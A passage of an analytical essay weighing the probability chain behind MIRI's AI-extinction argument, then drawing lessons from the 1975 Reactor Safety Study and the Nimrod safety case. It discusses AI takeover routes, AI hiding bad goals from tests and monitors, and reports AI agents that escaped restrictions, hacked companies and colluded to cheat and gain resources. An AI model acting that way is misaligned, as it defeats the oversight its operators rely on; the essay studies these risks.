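The conclusion that everyone will die depends on all six claims. The book's title depends on only five, because "if anyone builds it" assumes the second. MIRI also argues that governments could prevent the catastrophe by halting the work, but this is a reason the second claim might be false, not a further step towards extinction.

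Most of the claims can come true in several ways.

| Claim | Alternatives, any one of which would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1. Beyond human ability | Greater speed, larger memory, more computing power, or AI that improves itself |
| 2. Someone builds it | Any company, army or government, anywhere |
| 3. Long-term goals | Developers aim for them because they are useful, or they come with skill at long tasks |
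| 4. Wrong goals | The makers choose a bad goal, or they fail to give the AI the goal they chose |
| 5. Lethal behaviour | The AI uses up what people need to live, removes people as rivals, or ruins the Earth as a side effect of building |
| 6. Success | Any one of many takeover attempts |

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) calls the first claim disjunctive because any of several advantages would let AI outperform humans. But alternatives within one claim cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose each of the six claims could come true in three independent ways, each with a probability of 60%. Each claim would then be 94% probable, and if the claims were also independent of each other, the probability that all six hold would be only 67%.

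The argument's premises are probably not independent. An earlier version, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, makes each of its three main premises conditional on nobody making a breakthrough in alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend. One breakthrough would weaken all three premises, so multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the probability that all three are true.

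MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Even if the second claim is certain in that case, the other five, each judged assuming the earlier ones are true, must average about 98% for the product to reach 90%. In October 2026, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. This lower figure answers a different question, since it has to allow for the possibility of delays or a ban.

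The essay overstates the support for the first claim when it says that once AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips every human. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* objected that this was false of chess, essay writing and computer code, among other things. The reply conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" but defended the point behind it. The first claim could still be true, because slow progress can also pass human ability eventually. The concession weakens the sixth claim more, because people have longer to notice a dangerous system if AI takes years to go from mediocre to superhuman.

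### What the takeover story is for

Part II of the book is a story about an AI taking over the world, titled "One Extinction Scenario". *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise describes the story as an example with caveats. Part I ends with a chapter called "We'd Lose", so the main argument is complete before the story starts.

The story is a reply to people who cannot see how a computer program could kill anyone, so it only needs to be possible. Even if all its details are wrong, the sixth claim can still be true by another route. But readers tend to find an event more probable once someone has described a way it could happen, as support theory predicts. They can guard against this by estimating the probability of the sixth claim before reading Part II. If their estimate rises afterwards, they should be able to name the fact in the story that raised it.

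MIRI thinks nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, and compares humanity to a person playing chess against the program Stockfish, who can't predict any of its moves but can still be sure it will win. The comparison is a good reason not to demand a detailed plan, but it depends on greater intelligence being as decisive in the world as it is in chess. MIRI accepts that an AI thinking 10,000 times as fast as people would not invent things 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time. It expects the AI to need few experiments, as the designers of space probes do. Anyone who doubts this has a reason to doubt nearly every takeover route at once, including those nobody has described.

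### Five chances to avoid disaster

In his review of the book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog named five things that might prevent the catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes them in a long reply.

| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|
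| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods that work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog does not find 2.6% reassuring, noting that it is higher than the chance of dying in a car crash. But he thinks the book's near-certainty is unjustified. He says that giving each of the five stages a 90% chance of going wrong yields an overall probability of only 59%, and giving each 80% yields about one in three. The arithmetic is right (0.9^5 = 0.590 and 0.8^5 = 0.328).

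Harms replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and denied committing it, because he had assumed at every stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He contrasted his estimate with Silver's, arguing that a candidate who has passed the first three hurdles will very probably pass the rest, but an AI with the wrong goals that has given no warning may still be unable to kill everyone.

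Harms agreed that dividing an argument into stages can be useful, but thought Bentham's Bulldog had been inconsistent about the third stage. That stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed, yet several of his reasons for optimism there, such as rewarding good behaviour in many different situations, are forms of ordinary training. Harms suggested merging the second and third stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

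Merging the two steps does not change the total, because the 9% chance of failure is 30% of 30%. But it shows that Bentham's Bulldog has to be 91% confident that someone will make AI safe by one method or another. If he were asked this directly and said 80%, his total would be 5.8%. At 70%, it would be 8.6%, more than three times his published figure.

Another reader told Harms that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant the second stage to cover all ordinary safety methods, not only training on human ratings. Harms accepted that much of the criticism of that stage might therefore fail. But on that reading, the second stage would overlap even more with the third, which also includes some ordinary methods, such as reading an AI's written reasoning.

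Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. Someone could use an obedient AI to commit mass murder, one dangerous AI could do terrible damage in a world of safe ones, or people could gradually lose their influence to machines. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put the chance of disaster from people misusing AI at about 8%. Adding this to his 2.6% gives roughly 10%, so quoting 2.6% as his estimate of all extinction risk from AI leaves out most of that risk.

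Part of the gap between 2.6% and near-certainty arises because the two sides are answering different questions. The thesis begins with "if anyone builds it", so the first stage, whether anyone builds superintelligence, should not count. The fourth arguably should not either, because a shutdown after a near miss would keep anyone from building the more powerful AI that the thesis is about. Without those two stages, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate for the thesis is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, if his other figures stay the same. It would rise to 80% if he were sure that both kinds of safety method would fail, so most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether developers can control their systems' goals.

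### Everything that has to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argued that survival is unlikely because about fifteen things have to go right, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He was answering readers who thought he was predicting an unlikely series of disasters. On his list, for example, there must be a way to use advanced AI that keeps others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must not let its technology leak.

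This disjunctive argument for ruin makes safety conjunctive, because humanity survives only if all fifteen requirements hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, humanity's chance of survival would be about 3.5%. This calculation is open to the same objections as Silver's forecast, including several that Soares himself raised.

He agreed that the requirements are correlated through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. He added that no list of problems, however long, could push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be very competent, in which case each requirement has a 98% chance of holding, and that otherwise each has a 60% chance. Judged separately, each requirement has a 64%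 chance, and multiplying fifteen of these gives about 0.1%. The correct figure is 7.4%:

0.1 × 0.98^15 + 0.9 × 0.6^15 = 0.074

Nearly all of the 7.4% comes from the competent case. Adding a sixteenth requirement would hardly change the total, while doubling the chance of competence would roughly double it. So Soares's pessimism depends much more on his low opinion of how people would handle the problem than on the length of his list. His main evidence was the American government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private tests.

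Not every requirement is necessary, either. Soares acknowledged that a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation or poor cooperation between countries. He also mentioned that people might avoid the problem altogether, for example by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds an AI of this kind. Each exception raises the chance of survival. But Soares left the deliberate misuse of AI out of his figure, so it understates the risk.

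titotal, who later criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, found a missing premise. Soares's list shows how people might fail to make AI safe, but failure leads to extinction only if the AI then defeats humanity. titotal complained that Soares treated this as almost certain without even stating it. In the competence example, the risk of ruin is about 93% if a misaligned AI always wins and about 46% if it wins half the time.

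Bensinger replied to titotal that human thinking is far from the best possible. AlphaGo Zero took about three days of practice to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years, and most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. These examples make it plausible that AI will think much better than people do. They provide less evidence about how much this advantage would help an AI in a conflict where people start out controlling the factories, laboratories and weapons.

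### Ten routes that share one premise

A list of alternatives can also make a conclusion look too probable. Suppose a writer describes ten ways a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, such as an engineered virus or an attack on the food supply, and a reader gives each only a 10% probability. If the ten routes were independent, the probability that at least one would work would be about 65%, as in the example of alternative routes at the start.

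But all ten routes require that someone has built a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that someone does this, and that each route has a 50% chance of succeeding if they do. Each route then has a probability of 10%, as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds cannot be higher than 20%.

| How the reader combines the routes | Ten routes | Twenty routes |
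|---|---|---|
| Adds the probabilities | 100% | 200% |
| Treats all the routes as independent | 65% | 88% |
| Treats them as independent only if the shared premise is true | 20% | 20% |

MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and that "only one of them needs to work". This is a good reason to expect the AI to win if it exists and has the wrong goals, but it does not make the earlier claims more probable. The attempts may also share a second premise. If all ten plans need secrecy, and the AI has a 50% chance of keeping its preparations secret, the total probability falls to at most 10%.

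The total also grows when a reader is reluctant to give any danger a probability close to zero. Harms imagines someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence separately for each of the next hundred years, and chooses 99% each time because it feels reasonable. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction. Harms used this example to criticise Bentham's Bulldog for judging stages by general impressions, but in the example this habit makes extinction look likely instead of unlikely.

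Bentham's Bulldog's estimate can go wrong in the same way, because it also lists alternatives, in this case five ways humanity could be safe. Ordinary training, better methods and a timely shutdown may all depend on whether people can tell what an AI is trying to do. If there is a 70% chance that they can, and all three fail if they can't, the risk is at least 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%. That is about eight times his figure, even though 70% is no lower than the chance he gave to ordinary training alone.

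### A year of incidents

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book came out. By March 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, AI agents at OpenAI began to escape their restrictions and reached the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. Groups of these agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and an investigation in August found it was worse than the company had first implied.

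These incidents support parts of the argument. The agents pursued resources that nobody had meant them to have, as we would expect much more capable systems to do if the fifth claim is true. They also got past restrictions, which is relevant to the sixth claim. The incidents are weaker evidence for the fourth claim, because cheating on a task is very different from having goals that leave no room for human survival. The company's slow disclosure fits Soares's low opinion of how organisations behave under pressure.

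Bentham's Bulldog and Soares also disagreed about how people would react to a near miss. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 60% chance that people would shut the AI down, while Soares thought it was wishful thinking to expect a warning to wake people up. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation over the risk of extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the danger then surged and that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. This is a stronger response than Soares's remarks about COVID-19 would suggest, but still much weaker than the worldwide shutdown that Bentham's Bulldog's fourth stage requires.

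Critics mainly complain that the book takes too much for granted. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three premises that the authors defend at length and two equally important ones that they barely defend. Kraus (2025) makes a similar objection in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Harms replies to such objections that inconclusive evidence is a fault in what the reader knows, not in the idea, and that nobody should become as sure as the authors after reading one short book. This is a fair defence of the thesis, which may be true even if nobody can prove it. But a government deciding whether to ban superintelligence has to act on a probability, and each unsettled premise lowers the probability it can justify.

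Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* objects that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retells a story that circulated online between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI's values become unrecognisable during "FOOM", slang for extremely fast self-improvement. If the argument needs FOOM, it has a seventh claim that could be false. Harms says that the speed of progress is not essential to the book's case. If progress were slow, training could still produce the wrong goals, so the argument would not collapse. But developers would have many more chances to find and correct those goals, and governments would have more time to act, so the fourth and sixth claims would both be less probable.

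### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Safeguards should often succeed where earlier ones have failed if catastrophe needs several separate failures, but they should fail together if survival needs several separate successes and people are bad at all of them. Developers could measure this by recording how often a second safeguard catches dangerous behaviour that the first one missed. Suppose a monitoring system catches 90% of all dangerous actions in tests. If it also catches about 90% of those that remain after safety training, the two safeguards fail roughly independently, and multiplying small chances of failure is reasonable. If it catches only 20% of them, training may be teaching the AI to hide what the monitor looks for, and Bentham's Bulldog should assign much lower probabilities to the later stages of the argument.

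Governments' reactions to further incidents would provide similar evidence about competence. If a country handled one AI emergency well and then another of a different kind, that would count against Soares's view that people will fail at most of what he lists. If governments responded to several incidents with statements but no restrictions, that would support his view.

Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. MIRI argues that an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different position from one with such a chance, so tests on the first are weak evidence about the second. Suppose a reader thinks an AI is equally likely to have good goals or to be hiding bad ones. It would pass a test 99% of the time if its goals were good and 90% of the time if it were hiding bad ones. A pass then raises the probability of good goals only from 50% to 52%, while a failure lowers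 it to 9%. Further passes add even less if an AI that can hide bad goals in one test can usually hide them in the others. Tests that are hard to pass with bad goals, perhaps because they examine the AI's internal workings, would do more to settle the disagreement.

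## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study: failures that were not independent

Half a century ago, nuclear engineers began calculating how often safeguards fail one after another. A power reactor has several systems to stop its uranium-fueled core from melting and releasing large amounts of radioactivity. By the early 1970s, no American power reactor of the usual water-cooled type had melted, so nobody could estimate the risk by counting accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an earlier estimate from 1957, when the government polled experts. They put the chance of a severe accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the government admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

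The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) tried to calculate how likely serious reactor accidents were. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). With the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. They expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. They estimated a one in a million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would quickly kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The team thought its probabilities might be up to five times too high or too low.

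### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. In an example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling fails after 1% of these breaks, which melts the core, and the building around the reactor fails to contain the radioactivity in 10% of these meltdowns.

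| What happens after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, but the building holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | About 1 in 111,000 |
| Cooling fails and so does the building | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier events, as the chain rule requires. The 10%, for example, must apply to a building that has a melted core inside it and may be under much more pressure than usual.

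The 1% for emergency cooling is hard to observe directly, because plants almost never need the system. Engineers can calculate it with a fault tree, working back from the failure to its causes. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, but both draw water through the same valve and use the same power supply. Cooling fails if both pumps fail, if the valve sticks or if the power goes out. If each pump fails 5% of the time and the pumps are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the valve sticks 0.5% of the time and the power goes out 0.25% of the time, the probability that cooling fails is:

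1 − (0.9975 × 0.995 × 0.9975) = 0.01

Engineers can take the failure rates for pumps and valves from records of ordinary use, even if nobody has ever seen the whole system fail. The tree also shows them what to improve. In this example, the single valve causes twice as many system failures as the two pumps together, although it is ten times as reliable as either pump.

### Why backups fail together

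The tree includes the shared valve and power supply because the engineers knew about them. If the pumps also share a weakness that nobody has noticed, the 0.25% estimate is too low.

Treating failures as independent can cause a very large error when equipment is reliable. Suppose that two backup systems each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Adding a third backup with the same weakness would lower the independent estimate to one in a billion but leave the actual rate at about one in 10,000.

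On 22 March 1975, as Rasmussen's team was finishing its report, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire among the electrical cables. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) says that the fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. The plant had broken rules about keeping the cables of different systems apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that kept the pressure down, and their only source of extra water was a pump that was meant for another purpose and too small to be enough for long. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

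The team added an analysis of the fire to its report and estimated that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. Part of this calculation treated the failure of the last four valves as random and gave a 63% chance that they would have failed earlier than they did. But all four stopped because their shared air supply ran out, a common cause that the analysts overlooked even though the accident was famous for common-cause failure. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that travels 250 miles on one full tank would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

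Elsewhere the team tried to allow for common causes, but its method was arbitrary. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. The team estimated how often three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in, given that one rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three rods fail together once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures affect all three rods, they fail together once in a million attempts. The team took the geometric mean of these two extremes, which is once in a billion attempts.

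Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the truth lay halfway between the extremes in this sense, since the lower one was absurdly low. The ordinary mean would have been one in two million, 500 times higher. The choice of average matters here for the same reason as in the forecasts based on Carlsmith's premises. Actual failures were a better basis for an estimate. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had shown that the whole shutdown system did not work. The regulator's staff calculated from this one failure in 659 reactor-years that shutdown would fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate.

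### The Lewis review and the regulator's response

Lewis and colleagues accepted the method and recommended that the regulator use it more. Rasmussen's team had used it, for example, to find that a problem with one kind of valve was the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had since dealt with the problem.

The reviewers could not tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. The study probably underestimated the risk from common causes, but it also overestimated risk by giving the staff little credit for improvising, which had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The reviewers were certain, though, that the study understated its uncertainty. Data were scarce, and the team had studied only two reactors in detail before applying the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic device that made a core melt after one kind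 of failure ten times less likely, and some of the 98 lacked it.

A factor of five either way puts the rate of melts between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years. Lewis and colleagues did not propose a replacement for that factor, but a factor of 20, for example, would widen the range to between one in 1,000 and one in 400,000. At the highest rate in each range, a country with 100 reactors should expect a melt every 10 years instead of every 40.

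The industry disagreed more about the estimate than about the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's figures were probably 12 times too high and that its error ranges were too small by a factor of 13. Another industry report, which *WASH-1400* (1981) cites, found that the ranges might be too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

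In January 1979 Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Congress that the Commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The reviewers had found the summary soothing and misleading, and a later history by the Commission also describes it as hiding the uncertainty. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or types of accident, but not as the main basis for a decision.

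Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a routine fault in the water supply. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified routine faults, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was not giving them enough attention. The trees were therefore useful for identifying risks, even though the overall risk estimate based on them was unreliable.

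### Common causes and accident records since then

Engineers now usually add common causes to a fault tree as separate faults. The simplest model uses the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. It was a tenth in the example of the two backup systems. More detailed models use records of past failures to estimate how often two, three or more components in a group fail together.

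These models still depend on someone having recognised the cause. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of five plants included shared failures and links between systems that engineers had understood less well in 1975. It also advised caution about any estimate of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the calculations might omit something.

The accident record is a rough check on such estimates. Power reactors around the world have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 estimate would imply about one melted core if it applied to all of them. At least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The three at Fukushima count as one accident, because a single tsunami flooded the backup generators. Chernobyl's reactor was of a very different design from those in the study, so excluding it leaves two accidents,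 Three Mile Island and Fukushima. When one accident is expected, the chance of two or more is about a quarter, so the record is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low.

Smaller failures are much more common and can also test a plant's safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes using risk studies to judge how serious an actual event was. If inspectors in the earlier example found that one of the two pumps had been broken for months, they could recalculate the fault tree with that pump certain to fail, and the chance that cooling would fail would rise from 1% to 5.7%. If inspectors often find such problems, the original estimate was probably too low, even if no core has melted.

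### Branches missing from the tree

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people reviewing a fault tree would notice if it left out something important. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, which used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some students saw six kinds of problem and a branch for all other problems. Others saw only three of the six, plus the same final branch. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

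One of the shortened trees left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students with the full tree attributed 39 failures in 100 to these three causes and 7.8 to "all other problems", so students with the shortened tree should have attributed about 46.8 to "all other problems". They attributed only about twice 7.8, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the 39 failures. They assigned most of the rest to the three causes still on their tree. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

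In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This is the more dangerous mistake for a safety review, because an incomplete tree can make the whole system look safer. *Fault trees*, the original paper, also reports that a cause seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches, as support theory would later predict.

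Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure what each branch covers, or trust the tree too much. Whatever the explanation, reviewers can protect themselves by listing the ways a system might fail before looking at its designers' tree.

Rasmussen's team thought it had probably not missed any accident that would significantly change the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues replied that no such analysis can be complete, but disagreed among themselves about how much this mattered. Some thought unknown accidents would at most multiply the risk by a small factor, while others were less sure. Slovic and colleagues also doubted the study's confidence. When people give a range they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it 20 to 50% of the time, and the study had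 set its ranges in the same way.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculation cannot fully include the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should add this possibility themselves. If X is a disaster, its probability is:

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

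Here, "sound" means that the safety argument has no serious flaw. The formula has the same form as the one for an argument whose premises may be false. Suppose a report gives the chance of a disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The reader's overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

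Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case and in the calculations. In 1954, for example, American scientists expected a nuclear test to have the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because their model left out a reaction in one of the ingredients. Such errors are not especially rare. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were examined as closely as those in the top journals. Long arguments have more places to go wrong. A safety argument for an American particle collider had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

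The correction matters most when the original estimate is extremely low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the Reactor Safety Study was badly flawed and that, if it was, cores melt once in 500 reactor-years and an accident kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 reactor-years. The overall estimate for a melt then rises only from 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year to about 1 in 14,000, while the estimate for the deadlier accident rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 9 million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on global catastrophes. Listeners can learn almost nothing about the total risk from a figure that low, because the chance of a mistake is so much larger.

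The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. In the one-in-a-billion example, raising this probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the total to 1 in 10,000, while lowering it to one in a million lowers the total to 1 in 500 million. A flaw in a safety argument does not by itself make disaster likely, since there may be other reasons to expect safety. After the collider had been running for five years, researchers found that its safety argument had not accounted for the fact that people could only observe an Earth that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

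Critics also worry that the formula could justify banning anything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. That answer would not help a company building a powerful AI system, because people have proposed many ways such a system could do harm.

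The formula also lowers probabilities that are close to 100%. Suppose a critic argues that an AI catastrophe is 99% likely, but a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 20% if it is. The reader's overall probability is then 83%.

A second argument can reduce the chance that a flaw matters. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made should evaporate at once. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, natural collisions would already have made some, and these would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two safety arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each argument's 1% comes from flaws that affect both, because they share a theory or a data set, the chance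 rises to about 1 in 900.

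## The Nimrod safety case: a complete-looking argument for an unsafe aircraft

Reviewers could recalculate the figures in the Reactor Safety Study, but many safety cases consist mainly of written claims and reasons, so an auditor looking for the weak ones has little arithmetic to check. In March 2005 a British defence contractor, a government team and an outside adviser finished a case of this kind for the Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft. Eighteen months later a Nimrod caught fire in flight, and the cause involved a hazard they had listed.

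### From detailed rules to safety cases

For much of the twentieth century, British safety law consisted of separate rules for particular industries, which officials extended after each accident. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, officials could not keep these rules up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set general goals and left employers to work out how to meet them.

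The nuclear industry already had safety cases when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, thought an operator should use a safety case to demonstrate to itself that its operations were safe, and should keep discussing it with the regulator. The government made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992 and for military aircraft in September 2002.

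The Military Aviation Authority reduces a safety case to five questions. What is the system and how will people use it? What could go wrong? How bad could it be? What has been done about it? What happens if it goes wrong anyway? Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants to follow each claim through an argument to its evidence. One sample claim in *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for inspectors, is that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and expected faults. Test results might be the evidence, and the argument would explain why they support the claim. ONR also expects operators to point out weaknesses in the design and in the safety case.

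### The fire

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry and published its report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The pipe carried hot air through a compartment next to one of the fuel tanks. The fuel most probably overflowed from a valve further forward during mid-air refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints. A leaking fuel coupling inside the compartment was the next most likely source.

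The manufacturers had created this danger in three stages. They fitted the pipe in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that used its hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. If the fuel came from the overflow, the valve and the pipe were both working as designed, so a search for parts that might break would not have found the problem.

### How three organisations approved it

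The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the contractor, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

According to the inquiry's executive summary (reposted by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30% "unclassified", meaning nobody had decided how serious they were. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot pipe, was both. The inquiry also found that at meetings in 2004 the company let its customer believe the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

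The MOD team did not read the reports carefully before approving them, and it later classified H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. At the inquest, the leader of the MOD team admitted mistakes in the hazard assessment and called fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe a "fundamental design flaw", as Army Technology reported.

How strongly three approvals support a claim depends on whether the organisations checked it independently. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a serious error. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% if they check independently, but 20% if two of them trust the third. For the Nimrod, the chance was probably even higher, because BAE Systems knew its work was incomplete and may have expected the others to notice.

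### Belief in place of evidence

Haddon-Cave concluded that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a matter of filling in forms.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Nimrods had crashed before, and the crew of one had ditched in the sea after a fire they could not put out. The pipe, the air conditioning and the permanent refuelling equipment had been installed together for only about 17 years. If this combination had a 3% chance each year of destroying an aircraft somewhere in the fleet, there would still be a 60% chance of 17 years without such an accident. There had also been a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air pipe connected to the air-conditioning unit burst on another Nimrod.

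The size of the safety case made it look thorough. Haddon-Cave complained that contractors produce long documents partly to justify their bills and to give the reports a "thud factor". Crews at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, did not know the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to achieve safety.

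A long list of hazards can reassure readers even when it should worry them. An aircraft is safe only if every serious hazard is under control, so the claim that it is safe is conjunctive. An engineer who deals with 99 hazards and leaves one catastrophic hazard open has not shown that the aircraft is 99% safe. Haddon-Cave also found that safety cases tend to give trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention, which makes the important gaps harder to see.

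### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, thinks the problem lies in the method itself. After the spill, many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases. Leveson argued against this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her reasons in an email discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

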